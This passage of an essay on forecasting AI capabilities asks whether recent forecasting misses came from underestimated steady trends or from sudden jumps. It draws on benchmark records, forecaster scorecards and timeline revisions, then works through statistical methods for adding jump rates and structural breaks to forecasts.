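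Readers can use a forecaster's published percentiles to check how much room the forecast leaves for a jump. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the 50% time horizon at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives her median as 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. An extra year of progress would roughly quadruple that median, to 96 hours. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those percentiles would leave only about a 1% chance of a result that high. She may have had a fatter tail in mind, but the percentiles she published don't include one.

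A distant date is much weaker evidence of whether a forecaster expects steady progress or a jump. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, reported that the experts on its panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, under a demanding definition and assuming it arrives this century. A panelist could give a similar date while firmly expecting a jump. If she thinks AGI requires one missing insight, which has a 3% chance of being found each year, her median would be about 2049, and she would expect a sudden advance once it was found.

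AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, published in September 2026, has the same limitation. More than 1,000 researchers answered it in December 2024, so their views were 21 months old at publication. Earlier surveys in the series suggest that respondents don't work from a measured trend. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the 2023 survey gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Wording the same question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey held a year before. These medians probably reflect general impressions of difficulty, so it is hard to say whether the respondents assumed jumps or steady growth.

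### Contests and tournaments before 2026

In 2021, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate manipulation, predicting 70.4% when the best system reached 66.6%. Some forecasts made after the MATH result were still much too low.

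The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war and other risks. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts within their own group, and later worked in mixed teams. They could revise their numbers at each stage. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

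When the institute later scored the forecasts that had come due, the AI forecasts were the clearest failure. Four outcomes concerned AI capabilities: three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster expected the gold medal in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Many participants knew little about AI and regarded the progress of 2022 as hype, and months of discussion evidently did not correct this.

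Errors in other forecasts from before 2026 were less one-sided. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, examined a forecasting tournament with cash prizes and found that participants underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated several other measures, such as computing power. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the predictions that 352 AI researchers made in 2016 about 32 milestones to be "just right" overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, while the actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

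### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared AI progress over the previous 18 months with what various groups had expected (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd 2026). He ranked superforecasters and the general public as the most mistaken. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and company leaders were generally a little too optimistic. Todd included his own forecasts, several of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

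| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
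| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Todd predicted an 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion for all the frontier companies by the end of the year may have been too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. The comparison depends on which forecasts Todd chose, and most of the large misses concern tests with clear right answers. It is still useful that he published his own errors alongside everyone else's.

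He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. On Epoch's index, this would have meant forecasting about 11 points a year instead of 14. After 18 months, his forecast would have been 4 or 5 points too low, even without a jump. The compromise was reasonable at the time because the faster trend was less than a year old.

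Todd's second mistake was to expect percentage scores to rise linearly. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, an equal step from 10% would be another doubling, to 20%, but his intuition was closer to 12%. He says he had corrected both errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

Mathematics is harder to explain this way. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, which Todd considers probably correct, though full validation could take years. He had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. Forecasters had no long record of partial successes on famous open problems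 from which to extend a trend, so the result could be a real jump or a threshold effect.

### The AI Futures revision of 10 November

The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI's contribution to research was further behind. A post on the blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that date.

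By then, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model behind *AI 2027*. A large part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could automate all coding.

In April 2026, three months after publishing that model, the group moved its forecasts back toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. This and other changes moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made only small changes.

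On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's report on Anthropic implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%. According to thezvi, METR's team also hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year.

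The revision was large. The group's new milestone was a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030. Everyone in the group now thought it would probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

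The group got July or September 2027 by extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line, and mid-2028 by extending staff reports of their own productivity. It also ran its existing model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That date deserves less confidence than the dates from the simpler methods. If fewer than 4% of the runs reach the observed speed-up, the forecast depends on a small and unusual part of a model that has just performed badly. Adding an estimate that the speed-up was 1.2-fold in May gave slower forecasts.

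The forecasters looked for the source of their error in both the model's parameters and its structure. One of their leading explanations involves AI whose coding ability is already close to that of an Automated Coder. They call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They also wrote the update quickly and acknowledge that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt any would change the main result. The December model's assumption of small early speed-ups now looks like an obvious possible source of the error.

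METR was also uncertain about the size of the speed-up, and said that a total of 1.3-fold would not surprise it. If AI caused 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be about 1.2-fold, well within what METR had expected. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR reached a different conclusion using internal records, much of which outsiders can't see. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

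Other forecasters also revised their views. Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, now sees a reasonable chance of a disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of a government, within six months. Mother Jones describes this timescale as an outlier even among people worried about AI. His new view is consistent with his earlier arguments, since he always thought gradual progress could become very fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi (thezvi) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and suspects that many are making changes they should have made months earlier.

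This episode can be explained without a sudden jump. By the group's figures, AI's contribution rose from 1.2-fold in May to 1.7-fold in November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, or doubled about every three months. The model had included accelerating progress but predicted a slower acceleration.

### Dividing two misses into trend and remainder

To tell whether forecasters missed a jump or set the rate too low, one can compare their forecast with a trend already known when they made it. The part of the error that they would have avoided by following this trend came from their choice of rate. The rest might come from a jump, a further acceleration or a measurement error.

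Cotra's forecast is a good example because she explained her method. The leading model in January was Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% time horizon of about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. Steady growth from 5 to 24 hours over the 13 months from the model's release would double the horizon every 5.8 months, reaching about 6.7 hours after two and a half months. But Claude Opus 4.6, released at that point, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours.

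METR had already suggested that the recent doubling time might be three to five months. A four-month doubling time would have put the horizon at 7.7 hours, removing about a quarter of the error on a logarithmic scale. A three-month doubling time would have removed about half. In the four-month case, the remaining gap between 7.7 and 12 hours looks like two or three months of extra progress, but METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that the whole gap could be noise.

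For MATH, by contrast, the earlier trend explains none of Steinhardt's forecasters' 37.6-point error. The paper that introduced the benchmark found that larger models did only slightly better. At that rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40%, far more than anyone could build. A forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted almost no improvement by June 2022, and Steinhardt's forecasters predicted more progress than the trend implied.

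| | MATH in June 2022 | Time horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12.7% | 6.7 hours, on a steady path to 24 |
| Known trend | little change from 6.9% | 7.7 hours, with four-month doublings |
| Result | 50.3% | about 12 hours |
| Share of the error that the trend explains | none | about a quarter |
| Remainder | 37.6 points | 4.3 hours, within the measurement error |

Minerva succeeded because Google trained a large language model further on scientific and mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts. It scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem, so using many attempts added nearly 17 points. The forecasters had expected about 50% in 2025, so the result came three years earlier than they predicted. This was a jump on one benchmark, though a small one by the standards of AI Impacts. The forecast for MMLU, where Minerva's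 special training was less relevant, was off by only about 10 points.

Repeated errors can also help distinguish a jump from an underestimated rate of progress, because a single jump should surprise a forecaster only once, while a rate set too low will keep surprising her. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes repeated errors of this kind in software engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both exceeded the author's expectations. He could have attributed this to normal variation between models, but Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again, even though he already knew about the earlier two.

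Most of the recent misses came from underestimating steady progress. Todd and the AI Futures Project both found that they had set a rate too low. Other forecasters predicted FrontierMath's 2025 score almost exactly without assuming a leap. The strongest cases for missed jumps are in mathematics, where Minerva and the work on open problems both arrived years before most people expected. This record gives forecasters good reason to raise their estimates of steady AI progress, and weaker reason to expect more frequent jumps.

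### Solar power and the wrong steady rate

Forecasters can be badly wrong for years even about a technology that advances without sudden jumps, as happened with solar power. In 2009, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected in its main scenario that the world's solar capacity would grow roughly tenfold by 2030, or about 12% a year. Capacity had been growing by around 40% a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes just under seven years. The world passed the 2030 figure in about 2016.

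The known trend therefore explains essentially the whole error. In later reports, the agency raised its starting point to the latest total but still expected the amount installed each year to stay fairly flat, so each projection soon fell behind the actual total. Part of the reason is that the agency's scenarios assumed governments would keep to existing policies, so it didn't present them as simple predictions.

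Extending the old growth rate would eventually have failed too. A forecast of 40% annual growth from 2016 would have put the world's solar capacity in 2023 at about twice its actual level. The growth rate fell even as annual installations repeatedly reached new highs. AI forecasters who have just raised their assumed growth rates could make the same mistake.

### Breakthroughs that did not arrive

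People have also forecast many breakthroughs that didn't happen. In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would find a way within two decades to get controlled energy from nuclear fusion. Seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to the grid. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a bolder forecast from the early twentieth century. The American historian Henry Adams extended the doubling of coal output into a general law of acceleration and concluded that technological progress would become practically infinite by 2025.

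Several prominent forecasts about AI expected progress too soon. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expected machines to be able to do any human work within twenty years. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla began with a small service in one city in 2025.

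These examples don't yield a failure rate, because people tend to retell the most embarrassing forecasts and nobody has listed the rest. They also involve different mistakes. Adams assumed endless acceleration, while Hinton probably underestimated how much radiologists do besides read images. But the examples are a useful reminder that experts also overestimate progress, despite the recent run of underestimates. A forecaster who doubled her probability of a breakthrough whenever experts had been too cautious would have done badly on fusion for seventy years.

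Current company leaders have been too early more often than too late. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel's later dates with predictions by Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In late 2024, Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. He appears to have been wrong, since Epoch AI found in late 2026 that no model yet met its standard for an employee. Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his deadline hasn't passed yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turned a similar prediction from Anthropic into checkable claims and judged it unlikely to come true.

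Measures of real work also suggest later dates. Naam calculates that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of research tasks AI can do in practice by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the scenario predicted. A forecast can therefore underestimate progress on benchmarks while overestimating progress on work inside a company.

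Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, forecasters should expect it in six to 18 months. This rule would have worked well over his 18-month period, but it applies only to short-term claims about products and research already under way. Nobody has a comparable record for predictions such as Amodei's, which concern abilities that no existing system has.

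## Putting the chance of a jump into a forecast

A forecaster can guard against both missing a jump and setting the steady rate too low by accounting for each separately. She defines the question, fits a baseline trend with an error estimate, and removes past jumps from that trend. Then she adds future jumps and changes of slope as separate possibilities, tests the forecast on past data, and updates it as new scores arrive.

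The question should name the measure, the date and the models that count. One example is "In two years, will the best publicly released model score at least 40 points higher on a capabilities index than today's best?" The question should also specify the test conditions, since one model has scored 17.5% and 99.9% on the same test under different settings.

### The baseline and its error

The baseline should come with an estimate of its likely error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's value plus an average gain (the drift) and a random shock. Shocks don't fade in this model, so the forecast starts from the latest value rather than from a line through the whole record. If a score is now 4 points above its old line, the forecast stays 4 points above that line.

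Errors therefore accumulate. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, m the number of past yearly gains that go into the drift, and τ the number of years ahead. Then, if K is known,

expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the new shocks, one for each year ahead. The second comes from a mistake in the drift. An average of m noisy gains is typically wrong by K/√m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, so after τ years it has grown to τ × K/√m. The second term overtakes the first once the horizon is longer than the record. An index that gains 15 points a year, with yearly shocks of 3 points and ten past gains, would have these errors:

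| Years ahead | Expected gain | Typical error from new shocks | Typical error, including the uncertain drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 30 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 75 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 150 | 9.5 | 13.4 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. From each of many past dates, they fitted the model to only the previous six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good years tended to come in runs. In the example, their correction for this raises the typical two-year error from 4.6 to 5.6 points.

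This result gives some support to people who doubt the importance of jumps. Several of the records contain clear breaks, which Farmer and Lafond didn't model, but the breaks were too small and rare to ruin the forecasts. The errors also showed little sign of heavy tails. However, about three quarters of the technologies are chemical products, and all but five improved by 12% a year or less. The fast ones were much less steady. For transistors, yearly shocks were about half as large as the average yearly improvement, and for DNA sequencing they were about equal to it.

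The choice of technologies also makes the method look slightly better than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear power, that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole record. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known which ones to drop. Dropping them probably hides some disappointing trends, but is less likely to hide upward jumps.

### Taking past jumps out of the trend

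Suppose the index gained 150 points in the last ten years, 15 of them in a single jump. The average gain is 15 points a year, but gradual progress supplied only 13.5. A forecaster who extends the 15-point trend and then adds the chance of another such jump, at an average of one per decade, has counted jumps twice. Her average forecast rises to 16.5 points a year, although the record supports only 15.

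Farmer and Lafond calculate the drift by subtracting the value m years ago from the latest value and dividing by m. A 15-point jump anywhere in the last ten years therefore adds 1.5 points a year to a ten-year drift. If the jump happened in the last five years, it adds 3 points a year to a five-year drift. When the window moves past the jump, the estimated drift falls abruptly, even though the pace of progress hasn't changed.

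A past jump also inflates the yearly error. Nine gains of 13.5 points and one of 28.5 have a standard deviation of 4.7 points even without noise. Ordinary shocks of 3 points would raise the measured error to about 5.6. The forecaster should either remove the jump from both the trend and the error before adding future jumps, or leave it in both and add no future jumps. The second option gets the average right, but it treats a jump as ordinary noise, which is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

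If the record contains no jump, adding one to the forecast isn't double counting. All 15 points a year came from gradual progress, so she can consistently forecast 16.5. But she needs a reason from outside the record to expect a jump, such as the argument that AI lacks one important insight. The lack of a jump in the record wouldn't rule out her forecast, because if jumps average one per decade, 37% of decades have none.

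Forecasters have some choice in which past gains they count as jumps. Clements and Hendry (2010) similarly argue, in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, that a structural break, the economists' term for a lasting change in the behaviour of a series, is as much a feature of the forecaster's model as of the process that generates the data. A forecaster who labels every good year a jump will set her trend too low and her jump rate too high. Fixing a rule in advance is safer, for example that a gain counts only if it exceeds the median gain by more than three times the size of a typical shock.

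### Adding a jump rate and size

A simple case shows the effect of jumps most easily. Suppose a forecaster knows that the trend is exactly 15 points a year, and that the typical yearly error is 3 points, with each year's error independent of the others. Without jumps, she expects a gain of 30 points over the next two years, with a typical error of 3 × √2, or about 4.2. The chance of gaining at least 40 points is then about 1%, and the chance of gaining at least 30 is 50%.

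Now suppose jumps of 15 points arrive at random, once every ten years on average. They add an average of 1.5 points a year, so she lowers the gradual trend to 13.5 to keep the overall average at 15.

| Jumps in two years | Probability | Expected gain | Chance of at least 40 points | Chance of at least 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 27 | 0.1% | 24% |
| One | 16% | 42 | 68% | over 99% |
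| Two or more | 2% | 57 or more | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| All cases together | 100% | 30 | 13% | 38% |

The average forecast is unchanged, but the chance of a 40-point gain has risen from about 1% to 13%. The chance of a 30-point gain has fallen from 50% to 38%, because the most likely case is that no jump occurs and the slower gradual trend leaves the index a little short. The date by which she gives even odds of a 30-point gain is now about six weeks later. Allowing for jumps therefore makes very early arrival more likely, but it can make an on-trend result less likely.

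Widening the ordinary error to give the same overall spread wouldn't reproduce this pattern. It would leave the chance of gaining at least 30 points at 50% and give a 10% chance of gaining 20 or less, compared with 4% in the jump forecast.

The result depends on both the rate and the size of the jumps. The average gain is 15 points a year in every row below.

| Jumps per year | Size in points | Gradual trend per year | Chance of at least 40 points | Chance of at least 30 points |
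|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15 | 1% | 50% |
| 0.02 | 15 | 14.7 | 4% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 14.5 | 2% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 15 | 13.5 | 13% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 12 | 18% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 12 | 17% | 38% |

Jumps of 5 points hardly matter, because they are about the size of the ordinary two-year error, but larger jumps matter a great deal even when fairly rare. Doubling their size from 15 to 30 points cuts the chance of an on-trend gain to 25%, since more of the average depends on an event that probably won't happen within two years. Doubling their rate instead leaves that chance at 38%, because the extra jumps make up for the slower trend.

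The yearly error deserves as much care as the jumps. If it were 7.5 points instead of 3, the ratio of error to trend would be about the same as for transistors, and the chance of gaining 40 points would be 17% even without jumps. A broad AI index may well be steadier than the cost of a single product, since it averages many tests. But a forecaster who underestimates the index's yearly error could mistake a normal good year for a breakthrough.

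Choosing the rate is the hardest part. The historical rate of about 0.1% a year is for jumps worth at least a century of progress, but a 15-point jump here is worth one year. Reasoning models, which may have brought 11 to 18 months of progress, are the best recent candidate for a jump of that size. One such event in ten years would suggest a rate of 0.1 a year, but a single event is compatible with anything from one jump in about 400 years to one every two years. It therefore makes sense to average over several rates. If she gives equal weight to 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2, she gets about an 11% chance of a 40-point gain and a 41% chance of a 30-point gain.

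### Adding a change of slope

The pace of gradual progress may also change. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance that it immediately speeds up by 7 points a year and a 10% chance that it slows by the same amount. If 15-point jumps occur at a rate of 0.1 a year, these possible changes raise the chance of gaining at least 40 points from 13% to 17%, and of gaining at least 30 from 38% to 41%.

Over longer horizons, changes in a trend's slope matter more than single jumps because their effect keeps growing. Treating the two as independent is a simplification. Sharp changes of pace in technology have often accompanied jumps, so a forecaster might raise the chance of a faster trend if a jump occurs.

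If the slope has changed in the past, a forecaster has to decide how much of the older record to use. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding everything before the break isn't always best. An estimate based only on data from after the break is noisy because those data are scarce. Including older data reduces the noise but biases the estimate towards the old pace.

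Suppose progress ran at one pace for eight years, then changed to 15 points a year for the last two, and each year's gain typically differs from the underlying pace by 3 points. An average of the last two gains will typically miss the current pace by 2.1 points. Averaging all ten gains reduces that error to 1.5 points if the old pace was 13.5, but raises it to 5.7 if the old pace was 8. Older data therefore help only if the change was small. Since the date and size of a break are rarely certain, Pesaran and Timmermann also suggest averaging forecasts that use data from different start dates.

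The pace of Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024. Scores from before then are a poor guide to the current pace, but they still help estimate how often the pace changes. Pesaran and Timmermann's method can't supply that estimate because it assumes that no new break will occur during the forecast period.

### Testing the forecast on past data

The forecaster can test her method with the same procedure Farmer and Lafond used. She picks an earlier date, uses only the data from before it, and writes down the probabilities her method would have given. After repeating this for many dates, she checks whether events she gave a 13% chance happened about 13% of the time. She should also run the plain trend through the same test, because jumps belong in the forecast only if they improve it.

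Economists have tested a very similar method. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, allow new breaks to occur before the forecast date. They use past breaks to estimate how often a series changes its behaviour and by how much, and assume that future breaks will be similar. The forecast averages over the possibilities of no break, one break or several. Breaks get more weight at longer horizons because there is more time for one to happen.

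The researchers applied this method to the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast each month of the following five years. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignored future breaks. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell in the extreme tails of the forecasts about two thirds of the time for a version of the method that allowed no new breaks, and never for the full method.

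This evidence is encouraging but limited. It comes from one series and one five-year period, which seems to have contained a break around the end of 2000, so a method that expected breaks had an advantage. Interest rates also tend to return to earlier levels, and Pesaran and colleagues think their method works partly because it pulls forecasts towards past behaviour. AI scores rarely return to old levels. The Treasury bill record also contained six breaks to learn from, while Epoch's index has one that is reasonably well dated.

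A single series has too few jumps for an AI forecaster to test a jump rate, but she could pool many benchmarks, as Farmer and Lafond pooled technologies. Over 100 benchmark-years, she would expect ten jumps at a rate of 0.1 a year and five at a rate of 0.05. Even then, the two rates could easily produce similar counts by chance. Because benchmarks share causes, 100 benchmark-years also provide less information than 100 independent observations would.

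### Updating after a surprise

New scores change both the forecast and the estimated rate of jumps behind it. If the forecaster gives her initial belief the same weight as ten years of data with one jump, two more years without a jump lower her rate to one in twelve, or about 0.08 a year. One jump in those two years would raise it to two in twelve, or about 0.17 a year.

The forecaster can also compare the whole jump forecast with the plain trend. In the worked case, a two-year gain of 42 points is about nine times as probable under the jump forecast as under the plain trend, while a gain of exactly 30 points is about 1.6 times as probable under the plain trend. One clear leap therefore outweighs several ordinary results. Ordinary results are still evidence against jumps, so a forecaster who expects breakthroughs should lower her estimate of their rate when none arrives.

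After a surprising score, she also has to decide where the next forecast should start. Clements and Hendry think economic forecasts fail mainly because of unanticipated location shifts, which are sudden changes in the average level or growth of a series. Many economic models pull their forecasts back towards an old average, so they repeat the same error after every shift. As a remedy, Clements and Hendry study robust methods, which recover quickly from a shift. Their simplest example forecasts that the next change will equal the last one.

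Suppose a score has been rising by 15 points a year and then gains 30 in year two. It may have made a single 15-point jump on top of the usual gain, or its pace may have doubled permanently. The table shows the actual score minus each method's one-year-ahead forecast, in points.

| Forecasting method | Jump: year 2 | Jump: year 3 | Jump: year 4 | Slope change: year 2 | Slope change: year 3 | Slope change: year 4 |
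|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the old line | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Latest score plus 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Latest score plus last year's gain | 15 | −15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

All three methods miss by 15 points in year two and differ only afterwards. Starting from the latest score adjusts to the jump immediately but never catches up with the new slope. Repeating the last gain adjusts to the slope change immediately, but after a jump it wrongly predicts another. Robust methods miss the break itself because earlier data contain no trace of it, but they recover because the latest data already contain its effects, whatever caused it. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that their simple method doesn't really forecast but "closely tracks outcomes after the event".

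Quick adaptation also makes forecasts less accurate in ordinary years. The last gain includes a random shock, so using it as the forecast doubles the expected squared error. With yearly shocks of 3 points, the typical one-year error rises from 3 to 4.2. Clements and Hendry compare this to insurance, which people pay for even when nothing goes wrong. A forecaster can reduce the extra error by averaging several methods, although averaging helps little if the same break makes them all fail. She still needs a jump rate for the period before the break, which adaptation can't supply.

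### Abilities that have no trend yet

Every step so far requires a record of gradual improvement, and some abilities have none. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), a March essay on Epoch AI's site, argues that this makes pure extrapolation misleading. Erdil accepts that trends are often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the difficulty of the task and the resources the human brain needs for it.

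Erdil's best evidence is what earlier forecasters left out. A 2016 article listed what AI could and couldn't do at the time, but didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. A well-known 2013 economics paper assumed that computers could perform a task only if a programmer could specify the rules. In each case, people imagined future AI as a better version of the current kind. Erdil expects many sudden new abilities over the next decade and thinks forecasts should allow for them.

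Erdil also estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030. Computers in 2025 already had enough power to match rough estimates of what a brain uses, so he infers that what's missing is a better learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 operations, a limit set by physics. AI developers had used perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 in total. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in between, and that this total will grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. Starting from 10^30, a thousandfold increase covers three of the fifteen remaining powers of ten, or 20%. He halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

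A 10% chance spread over about five years is roughly 2% a year, so the calculation can provide a starting rate where no record exists. But the result depends heavily on the assumption about powers of ten. If the search needed at most 10^40 operations, the same reasoning would give 30% before halving. The calculation also estimates when AI might reach a certain level, not whether it would get there suddenly, since developers could find the right algorithm through many small improvements.

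The essay's failed predictions are mostly about which abilities AI would gain, and a forecaster can be wrong about that while being right about the overall pace. For example, the best score on Epoch's index stayed close to its steady trend from August 2025 to September 2026. Some abilities also now have a trend that they lacked when the essay was written. Erdil wrote that there were no high-quality benchmarks for remote work and that the systems of the time would do very poorly on one. By October 2026, the leading models averaged 65% on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff.

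Erdil also warns that a straight line through very low scores can put success decades or centuries away. Dividing the score by its shortfall from 100%, as with ARC-AGI-3, partly solves this. If the score is exactly zero, the forecaster has no trend to extend, and a rough rate estimated from first principles is better than a flat line. For a broad index with several years of data, the forecast should rest mostly on the trend.

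### Probability and preparation

How much to prepare for a jump depends on its probability, the harm it would cause, and the cost of safeguards. Suppose a 40-point gain within two years would cause 100 units of harm without safeguards, and that safeguards costing 4 units would prevent all of it. They are worth buying if the chance of such a gain is above 4%. The plain trend gives a chance of about 1%, or about 1 unit of expected harm, so the safeguards would not be worth buying. The jump forecast gives 13%, or 13 units of expected harm, so they would be.

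The disagreement about jumps changes the decision only when the safeguards cost between about 1% and 13% of the harm. If the harm would be 1,000 units, the safeguards are worth buying whether the forecast is 1% or 13%, and if it would be 20 units, they aren't worth buying under either forecast.

It is therefore a mistake to raise the probability of a jump because the harm would be terrible. The size of the harm enters the calculation separately, so including it in the probability counts it twice. An inflated figure would also mislead people with other concerns. A company whose plans fail if the index gains less than 30 points faces a 50% risk under the plain trend and a 62% risk under the jump forecast, and it needs a number that nobody has adjusted to justify safeguards. Clements and Hendry note that the better of two forecasts can depend on what its user stands to lose, which is a good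 reason to publish the whole range of probabilities rather than a single date.

Whether to prepare in advance also depends on how long preparation takes. If the safeguards could be ready within a week of a surprising score, and the harm would take months to develop, a regulator could wait for the jump before reacting. If the safeguards take a year to build, she has to decide before she sees a jump, using an estimated jump rate that may be based on a single past event.

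## Whether economic forecasts should allow more for jumps

Forecasters who expect AI to improve very quickly and economists who expect ordinary growth could both be right if new abilities take decades to affect output. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project thought automated AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Earlier that year, the median economist in a survey expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, about as fast as it grows now. An economic forecast therefore needs to estimate the chance of a jump in capability, how much the jump would raise output, and how soon.

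### Growth if AI progress is rapid

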